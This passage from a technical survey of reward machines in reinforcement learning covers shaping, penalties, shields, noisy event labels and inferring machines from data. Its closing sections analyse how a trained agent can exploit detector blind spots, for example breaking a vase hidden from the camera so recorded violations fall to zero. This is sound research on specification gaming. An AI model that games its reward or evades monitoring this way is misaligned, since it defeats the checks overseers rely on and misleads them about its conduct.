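An agent that breaks a decoration therefore receives an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1.0, far more than for an ordinary step. Shaping still doesn't change the optimal policy, because the potentials in the middle of a run cancel out. Over n steps, shaping adds γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start), which is 0.9 for every run that ends in a terminal state. A run that delivers on step 4 therefore has a higher shaped return (0.729 + 0.9 ≈ 1.63) than a run that breaks a decoration on step 3 (0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9).

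This cancellation is also why terminal states must share one potential. If the violation state had a potential of −10, shaping would lower the return of a run that breaks a decoration on step 3 by 7.29 and would change the task.

The flaw affects the agent during learning. If all estimates start at zero, the agent's first broken decoration looks better than anything else it has tried, and it may break more until its estimates for other moves catch up. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that relates shaping to a change in the starting estimates. Starting at zero with shaping is equivalent to starting at −0.9 or −1 without it, so a reward of 0 for a broken decoration looks like an improvement. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their tabular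 estimates at 2, which is equivalent to starting at 1.1 or 1.0 without shaping.

A barrier reward with a penalty B above 1 also removes the incentive to break a decoration, because the shaped reward for breaking one is then negative (either 0.9 − B or 1 − B).

Another solution is to choose different potentials. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, by Camacho, Varley and colleagues, sets the potential to γ raised to the number of machine steps left to the goal, and uses the shaping term as the whole reward. In the coffee machine, the potentials are then 0.81 without coffee, 0.9 with coffee and 1 at the goal. The paper's tasks involve stacking and placing blocks and have no violation state, but the goal is unreachable after a violation, so the natural potential there is 0. Breaking a decoration then earns −0.81 without coffee or −0.9 with it, and complete runs rank the same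 as under the original reward.

### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM and HRM with ordinary learning on the product in four environments. In the office, the four tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, all without breaking decorations. The agents switched tasks after every episode. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks and clearly outperformed ordinary Q-learning. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. CRM's lead was smaller when the agents trained only on the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning but not HRM.

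The results were similar in a Minecraft-like grid, where agents collected materials and made objects from them. Rewards were rarer there, so the gap was much larger, and ordinary Q-learning was unlikely to learn the tasks.

In "water world", the agent moves around a box and touches coloured balls. Two of the ten tasks impose a strict order, such as red, then green, then blue, and the agent fails if it touches any other colour in between. Touching green is therefore a violation until the agent has touched red, when it becomes the next step. CRM performed best both on all ten tasks together and on a single strict-order task. Shaping lowered every method's performance in the ten-task experiment.

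The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In one task, it had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM completed about 9 laps and HRM about 6, because HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot before turning. Ordinary learning did no better than random, even after 30 million steps. HRM did best in the other task, where the robot ran in a straight line through a series of checkpoints. Reaching each checkpoint at speed helped, and each checkpoint gave the options a learning signal.

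These experiments provide a baseline for learning speed but not for violations. A violation ended the episode with no reward, and the researchers reported the average reward per step, which can be the same for a slow agent and one that commits violations. Suppose the best policy delivers coffee in 10 steps, for an average of 0.1. An agent that always takes 20 steps averages 0.05, and so does one that delivers in 10 steps half the time and breaks a decoration on step 10 the other half.

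The extra updates also take computing time. The table shows average training times without shaping.

| Environment | Ordinary learning | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
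| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, back and forth | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

With many tasks, CRM can take more than 30 times as long, because it updates the estimates for every machine state of every task. The extra computation is usually worthwhile for a physical robot, because saving robot time and avoiding accidents matter more than saving computation.

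### Later tests of reward machines

In more recent research, CRM does less well on difficult control problems. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) compares its algorithm, ACQL, with two others on three simulated robots. One is CRM with shaping, which ends the episode at a violation. The other is the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which trains a separate policy for each goal and penalises every unsafe step by 1,000. The table shows how often the trained policies satisfied the whole specification in two of the five tasks.

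| Task | Robot | ACQL | LOF | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in either order | Point mass | 98.8% | 100% | 61.3% |
| | Quadcopter | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| | Four-legged robot | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach one goal and avoid a region | Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| | Quadcopter | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| | Four-legged robot | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

CRM mostly failed even without a forbidden region, so its results are weak evidence of how well ending the episode enforces a constraint. The robots rarely reached a goal by chance, and CRM can't learn from a reward that no machine state ever produces. ACQL avoids this problem by treating the places a robot reached as if they had been its goals. Without this technique, ACQL's average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

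LOF could reach goals, but it rarely reached them while avoiding the region, despite the penalty of 1,000. Manganaris and colleagues didn't vary the penalty in this comparison, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have worked better.

ACQL learns to predict the lowest level of safety in the rest of the run, and allows only actions that keep this level above a limit. When the researchers replaced this constraint with the standard one, a limit on the discounted total of a separate cost, the average success rate on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

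Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, train on the product without CRM. They give the machine's state to PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy. CRM doesn't fit such algorithms directly, because its extra experiences pair an action with machine states in which the policy might not have chosen it. Their framework instead uses temporal logic to detect when an agent is stuck in an unproductive pattern, and can then end the episode. Falah et al. (2025), in *Continuous-Time Reward Machines*, extend counterfactual experience and shaping to tasks in continuous time.

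### Why an agent has to break the rule to learn from a penalty

Until it has stepped on a vase, the penalty for breaking one has no effect on the agent's estimates. The size of the penalty, B, therefore affects only how much the agent learns from each violation.

Suppose the estimate for stepping onto a vase starts at 2, as in the office experiments, and the agent has already learned the value of a clean route, 0.31. Each violation moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards −B. The table shows how many violations it takes before the agent prefers the clean route.

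| Penalty B | Violations needed, α = 0.5 | Violations needed, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

A larger penalty reduces violations only up to a point, because the agent still needs at least one for each combination of cell, machine state and action that it has to rule out. An office with six vases, each reachable from four sides, has 24 moves that lead onto a vase. With four machine states, ordinary Q-learning may have to rule out 96 combinations, whereas CRM can cover them with 24 violations. The agent usually needs fewer violations than this, because it has no reason to test vases far from its route.

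Random exploration adds violations that no penalty can prevent. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, an agent next to a vase steps onto it with a probability of 0.025, however low the estimated value of that move is. If its route passes through five cells that are each next to a vase, it breaks a vase in about 12% of episodes. Q-learning doesn't correct for this, because it estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, without random moves, so the agent has no incentive to take a wider path around the vases while it is exploring.

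One solution is to remove an action permanently once it causes damage. The algorithm in *Assured RL* (2020) keeps a table of "barrier" values that start at zero. When an action causes damage, or leads to a state where every further action does, the algorithm sets that action's value to minus infinity and the agent stops choosing it. In a deterministic office, this limits the agent to 24 broken vases in total, even with random exploration. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that an algorithm of this kind finds all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. It also describes a trade-off between how long the agent takes to detect unsafe actions and how much it is exposed to unsafe events. To avoid even the first violation, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as the model a shield uses.

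### When a penalty stops the agent from exploring

Penalties can also prevent an agent from learning the task. *ROSARL* found that larger penalties slow convergence, but even a small one can stop progress if the agent incurs it before finding any reward.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path to a goal. An agent that steps off the path returns to the start, so it must find the path by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one version, each step off the path also carried a penalty of 1/128, where 128 is the maximum number of steps in an episode. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the optimal policy is the same in both versions.

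Six types of neural network, five with memory and one without, succeeded in between 6% and 20% of test episodes when trained without the penalty. When trained with it, all six had a success rate of zero. The agents had learned to move around on known safe squares until time ran out. This was reasonable given their experience, because an episode with 30 falls incurs a penalty of about 0.23, and exploring is worthwhile only if the agent reaches the goal often enough to offset that.

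An exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for observing something new, solved the problem for the networks with memory. With one such bonus, the two best networks succeeded in 55% and 58% of episodes despite the penalty. The bonus works by making the agent willing to fall off the path again. If each fall were a real accident, the agent would be having accidents in order to make progress. The penalty did not cause a similar collapse in a second environment, where the agent had no similar way to avoid all penalties.

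The same study shows why the machine's state can be a valuable input. A reward machine with one working state can reproduce the MysteryPath reward, because the agent earns 1 at the goal. Such a machine doesn't record the path, so its reward doesn't directly help the agent learn what to remember. Without any bonus, adding a reward of 0.1 for each new step along the path raised the success rates of the same two networks from 16% and 17% to 75% and 67%. Equally frequent rewards for revisiting known squares lowered every memory network's success rate to 7% or less. More frequent rewards helped only when they were tied to what the agent had to remember.

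Very large penalties also cause a problem for neural networks, because one network estimates values for many states. With a squared-error loss and an estimate of 0, a target of −1,000 produces an error signal 1,000 times as strong as a target of 1. A single broken vase can therefore distort the estimates for unrelated parts of the office. Camacho and colleagues recommend keeping target values near zero to make training large networks more stable. Their loss function also limits the effect of any single error, but with a penalty of 1,000, the network then needs many updates to reach the correct value.

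### Counting violations during training

Studies that count violations during training find that fast learning and safe learning can conflict. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far agents exceed their cost limit throughout training. P3O, an algorithm that adds a penalty to its training objective when the agent exceeds the limit, learned faster than two methods with Lagrange multipliers on five of eight tasks, but it had the highest total violation on seven of the eight. On a task with a running humanoid, it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average.

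Filters usually do better, but a learned filter lets violations through early in training. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a mask while the agent learns its task. The share of training episodes with a violation is highest at the start, when the mask is untrained, then quickly falls to nearly zero, well below the shares for ordinary PPO and PPO with a multiplier.

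*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties, multipliers and filters more closely. The agent drives through a simulated city to a goal, avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians. It has four options, one for each direction in which it can drive to the next junction. For each option, a separate network, the safety critic, estimates the probability that the whole drive will be safe. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by this estimate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent is choosing between two options with equal probability, and their estimated safety is 0.9 and 0.1, the shield makes it choose the safer one 90% of the time.

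Over ten runs on each of two maps, the new method had significantly fewer violations than ordinary PPO, a one-step shield and three unshielded agents that used the same options (one plain, one with a penalty and one with a multiplier). On the larger map, an agent that learned the safety critic during training had 87% fewer violations than the plain option agent and 83% fewer than the one with a multiplier. With a critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero.

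This advantage depends on prior knowledge. The shield had correct safety rules and perfect sensors for the four neighbouring cells, so it could detect an immediate danger before the agent had experienced one. Training the critic in advance also requires driving data, and collecting it can cause violations.

The method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires even more prior knowledge because it needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. It corrects each action so that the robot can always return to a region known to be safe. It achieved 100% safety on a lane-keeping task and a quadrotor manoeuvre, and performed better than every alternative tested.

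## What happens when the event labels or the machine are wrong

The shield in the simulated city had correct rules and perfect sensors, and most experiments on reward machines assume the same. In a real office, the labelling function needs a camera to detect the broken vase, and it can report an event that did not happen or miss one that did. Somebody also has to write the machine, which can encode a different rule from the one they intended. Even if both are right, the agent may find behaviour that produces acceptable labels but defeats the purpose of the rule.

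### False alarms and missed events

Suppose the reward machine for the coffee task has a barrier reward of −B on each edge into its violation state, u₂. The agent collects coffee and crosses bare floor, but a reflection in the camera image causes a false label for a broken decoration. The machine moves from u₁ to u₂, and the agent receives −B even though it never broke the rule. No event leads out of u₂, so the agent also gets no reward for delivering the coffee.

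If the agent breaks a vase and the camera misses it, the machine stays in u₁. The agent then earns the full reward of 1 for its delivery, and the machine's state does not record the violation.

False alarms add up over an episode because the violation state is permanent. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a compliant run of 100 steps avoids a penalty with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the machine penalizes about 63% of compliant episodes of that length.

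| Steps in the episode | 1% false alarms per step | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.9% |

A one-state machine that charges B for every reported breakage makes just as many mistakes, but each one affects a single step.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. An agent that breaks no decorations still has a 63% chance of being penalized within 100 steps, so breaking one raises the probability by only 37 percentage points, to 100%. Without discounting, the penalty has to be about 2.7 times as large to deter the agent as strongly as it would without false alarms. A penalty of minus infinity doesn't deter the agent at all, because false alarms give every policy an expected return of minus infinity.

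If the episode continues after a false alarm, the agent remains in u₂, where it can neither earn the delivery reward nor incur a second penalty, so it has no reason to avoid real vases. The automata of Neufeld and colleagues, which return to their initial state after most violations, would limit the effect of a false alarm to one undeserved penalty.

A sensor with a low error rate can still often be wrong when it fires, if the event it detects is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it is not. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is only 65%, because the sensor can fire by mistake in any of the 106 cells without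 coffee.

The same calculation gives worse results for violations, because a well-trained agent rarely commits them. As it breaks the rule less often, a larger share of its penalties come from false alarms. If the agent steps on a decoration once in 1,000 steps, only 9% of the alarms from such a sensor are real.

In practice, labeling errors are often not independent. A camera that mistakes a doormat for a vase will probably do so every time, and the agent will learn to walk around the doormat. This adds a few steps if there is another way in, but if the doormat lies in front of the only entrance, the agent may never deliver the coffee.

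### Keeping a probability for each machine state

Instead of committing to one machine state, an agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. Let b(u) be the probability that the machine is in state u, and let P(σ) be the probability that σ is the set of events that are true at this step. The new belief is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over all u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′.

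In the coffee example, the agent starts almost certain that it has no coffee. After the sensor fires, its belief is 35% for "no coffee yet" and 65% for "coffee collected". The policy takes these probabilities as input instead of a single state.

Parac and colleagues also calculate the reward from the belief. In their tasks, the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so the reward for a step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real then gives the agent a reward of about −0.09 instead of −1.

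The formula wrongly treats every reading as new evidence. If the agent pushes against a wall and stays on the coffee cell for two more steps with the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

The estimated probability that the agent is in a violation state can only rise. Suppose six of the 108 cells have decorations and the decoration sensor is as accurate as the coffee sensor. Each reading of no decoration leaves a 0.06% chance that the agent is standing on one. After 100 steps with such readings, the formula gives a 5.8% probability that the agent has broken the rule. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem can persist even with the best possible event detector. In the paper's counterexample, a later observation shows that an event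 never happened, but the formula cannot remove the probability it has already moved into a state with no exit.

### How the choice of belief changes behaviour

Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the machine's state when the agent cannot observe the true labels:

- The naive method takes the most likely events at each step and keeps a single machine state.
- Independent belief updating uses the formula above.
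- Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to predict the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are related.

The table describes what the trained agents did in three small environments.

| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several places |
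| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen | Cleans it | Stays outside | Cleans it |

The constraint in the traffic-light task depends on history, and the penalty for violating it arrives only when the agent gets home. The agent's camera faces forward, so the agent cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method always records "no violation" when the agent does this. Independent updating records a possible violation, which was enough for the agent to learn to wait.

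In the kitchen, independent updating does worse than the naive method. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent cannot check from outside. Independent updating counts each step outside as another one-in-three chance that the chore is done, so after t steps the agent's belief that it is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or 98% after ten steps. The agent therefore wanders outside until it is almost certain that the kitchen is clean.

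Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as an agent with the true labels in all four environments, including a simulated robot task. But outside the gold-mining example, its model needed 2,000 training episodes with the correct machine states recorded. Li and colleagues warn that such a model may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur. The transition into a constraint's violation state is likely to be rare in the training data unless somebody deliberately collects examples of violations.

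All the agents also trained on rewards computed from the true labels, so the agent that reversed through red lights received the correct rewards but kept an incorrect record of what it had done.

### Learning the machine from noisy runs

Sometimes the designer cannot write the machine and has to infer it from data. Parac and colleagues do this while the agent trains. For every noisy run, their system generates ten possible versions by randomly choosing whether each event occurred, according to its probability. A logic-programming tool then searches for a machine that correctly classifies these runs as successes, failures or unfinished, favoring simple machines. If the belief at the end of recent runs differs too much from their outcomes, the system infers a new machine and starts training the policy again.

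They tested the method on three office tasks and three versions of water world, at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 means that a reported event is real 80% of the time. On the office map above, a coffee sensor with this confidence would be right on 99.5% of steps, so the noise is milder than it sounds.

Agents with learned machines generally matched agents with correct hand-written ones, but needed more training. The main exception was a task with four locations to visit in order, where performance fell at a confidence of 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors, but it did worse under noise, and it failed to converge on the four-location task. A recurrent network with no machine solved none of the office tasks.

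Agents had more trouble learning longer tasks because fewer of the successful runs were free of labelling errors. At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle with four and did much worse with five.

These results are weaker evidence about constraints than about task events, because the main tests added noise only to events that the agent needed first, such as finding coffee, and the decoration sensor was perfect. In a smaller test, the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, and the learned machine did better than the correct hand-written one. With the correct machine, false readings of coffee and office gradually increased the belief that the task was finished, which could end the episode too early. The learned machine slowed this increase.

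Another test replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. The decoration classifier had the lowest average F1 score, 0.59, compared with 0.94 for coffee. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real events detected, and a perfect score is 1. Agents ended up performing suboptimally with both learned and hand-written machines.

The method also assumes that the agent always knows whether a run has ended in success or failure. This is reasonable if a supervisor stops the robot after every breakage. If nobody notices the broken vase, the run counts as a success and the system learns the wrong rule from it.

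Labelling errors can leave no machine that fits the data. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-cell office in which the agent's map wrongly shows an obstacle on the coffee cell and an office in three cells instead of one. An agent that collects coffee and delivers it correctly earns a reward of 1, but the false obstacle has already put the machine in its dead state. No other machine fits either, partly because one of the two false offices has exactly the same label as the real one. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps a belief about the events in each cell and corrects it with further sensor readings. It provably finds an equivalent machine eventually if the estimated labels become more likely right than wrong and the episodes are long enough. Keeping a separate belief for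 every cell is difficult when the agent's position is continuous.

### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a machine by observing how an expert acts, without access to its rewards. They turn the search into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions:

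1. For every pair of machine states i and j and every label k, a variable records whether k moves the machine from i to j. Each state must have exactly one next state for each label.
2. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the office, an expert next to the door walks in if it has coffee and walks away if it does not.
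3. The solver starts with one machine state and adds more until it can meet all the conditions.
4. A separate algorithm finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

Histories of length |S|u² are always enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid, this bound is 256, but histories of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their states.

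In another experiment, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. Success led to a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d gave a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. In both cases, the robot's later actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour did not show whether it had succeeded or failed.

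The solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fitted this behaviour, and one with three states. Since the method stops at the smallest size that works, it would return the three-state machine, in which success and failure presumably share a state. That machine can still discourage d through the reward on an edge, but its state no longer shows whether the robot broke the rule, so a designer would have no separate violation state to attach a shield or a cost to.

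The guarantee requires knowing how the expert would act after every possible history up to the given length, including histories with violations, but real demonstrations are finite. If a careful expert never steps on a vase, no run shows what happens afterwards, so the solver can return a machine whose state doesn't change on event d. The reward algorithm may still assign a penalty to d if the expert takes detours around vases, but if no vase lies near the expert's usual routes, the demonstrations won't contain such detours.

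Parac and colleagues face a similar problem during training. Once the agent has learned to avoid decorations, failed runs become rare, and a system that tolerates noise may treat them as errors. In one of their examples, the system leaves out one of two valid goals because adding an edge to the machine carries a penalty of 6 points, while ignoring the runs that need it carries a penalty of 5. The system could remove a violation edge for the same reason. To counter this, Parac and colleagues give more weight to rare outcomes and add examples generated from the previous machine.

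Neither measure helps if the environment prevents the violation. If the only way into the office leads through the coffee station, no run can break the rule "never enter the office before collecting coffee". The inferred machine would probably leave out coffee, and would be wrong if the office gained another entrance.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the labelling function and the machine, using only the sequence of environment states and the expert's actions. Histories of length |S|u² are again sufficient, which is 1,600 for an office with 100 cells and a machine with four states. To reduce the amount of data needed, the active version of the method requests extensions of particular runs. The inferred labels are only groups of cells that explain the behaviour, so a person still has to work out which group means "decoration".

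### Machines and labels from language models

When a language model writes the machine, as in *ARM-FM*, a model's review may catch an obvious omission but does not prove that the machine is correct.

Suppose a model writes the reward machine for the coffee task but omits the edge for a broken decoration in u₁, where the agent already has coffee. Even if every label is correct, the agent can break decorations while carrying the coffee and still earn a reward of 1. A test in which the agent breaks a decoration before getting coffee would not reveal the mistake.

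If the designer also has an LTLf formula for the rule, a program can compile it into a second machine and compare the two. The program checks every combination of their states, of which there are at most 16 if each machine has four states. Here it would find that the machines disagree after two steps, coffee and then a broken decoration. The comparison only shows whether the original machine matches the formula, so somebody still has to judge whether the formula expresses the intended rule.

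Language models can also supply labels. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, pictures of the traffic-light environment and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. They tested the answers indirectly by measuring how much probability the resulting beliefs assigned to the true machine state on 100 test runs. GPT-4o did almost as well as a classifier trained on correct labels. The question was simple and the pictures were clean drawings, so the result is weak evidence that the model could recognise a cracked vase on a cluttered desk.

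### Blind spots that the agent can exploit

A learning agent gets higher rewards wherever the labelling function misses violations, so it can learn to seek out those errors. An average error rate doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that the agent's choices don't affect when errors happen.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a 6-step route that breaks a decoration on step 3 and a clean 12-step route, with γ = 0.9. A detected violation ends the episode with a penalty of B. If the camera misses the violation with probability m, the short route has an expected return of 0.59m − 0.81B(1 − m), and the clean route has a return of 0.31. With B = 1, the agent prefers the short route once m exceeds 80%. Raising B to 10 raises this threshold to 97%, and raising B to 100 raises it to 99.7%. If a pillar completely hides one vase from the camera, m is 1 for that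 vase, and no penalty can deter the agent from breaking it.

The camera may miss only 1% of breakages while the agent explores at random. After training, the agent may take the route behind the pillar every time, so the camera misses every breakage. The designer would see recorded violations fall to zero and might conclude that the agent had learned the rule.

The labels can also be accurate and still fail to capture what the designer intended. If event d means "the agent is standing on a decoration", an agent that knocks a vase over with its tray does not trigger it. The boat that shuttled over one arrow tile was a similar case, since every crossing it was credited for was real and in the right direction.

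An agent may also be able to exploit rewards based on its beliefs. Under the method of Parac and colleagues, it could in principle earn reward by staying where the sensor reports an office, because repeated readings increase its belief that it has succeeded. They found that correlated readings had little effect in their experiments.

### Which errors affect costs and shields

A machine that outputs costs uses the same labels as one that outputs rewards, so false alarms and missed events affect it too. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a policy that never breaks a decoration has a measured violation rate of 63.4% over 100 steps. Unless a policy can finish the task in far fewer steps, no policy can keep the measured rate under a 1% limit, and the multiplier keeps rising until the cost outweighs the task reward.

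A designer who knows the false-alarm rate can raise the limit to compensate. But a policy that actually breaks a decoration in 1% of runs has a measured violation rate of 63.8%, and reliably distinguishing it from one that never does would take roughly 70,000 episodes.

For a rule such as "never break a decoration", each error in a shield's map affects only one location, and errors do not build up over an episode. A shield for a rule about history is more vulnerable. Under "never enter the office before collecting coffee", one false report of coffee makes the shield allow the agent into the office for the rest of the run. If the chance of a false report is 1% per step, this happens in 63% of 100-step runs in which the agent never collects coffee.

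A missing edge does the same damage whether the designer uses the automaton for penalties, costs or a shield. With costs or a shield, the agent still earns more reward by taking a shortcut that the cost function does not register or the shield does not block.

However, only a reward can give the agent credit for an event that never happened. An ordinary cost is never negative and a shield only removes actions, so their errors make the agent either too cautious or not cautious enough. If the camera mistakes a cupboard for the office, a reward machine gives the agent a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the cupboard, and the agent will go there whenever the cupboard is closer than the office. Moving the constraint into a cost or a shield does not prevent this, since the task reward still depends on the same camera.
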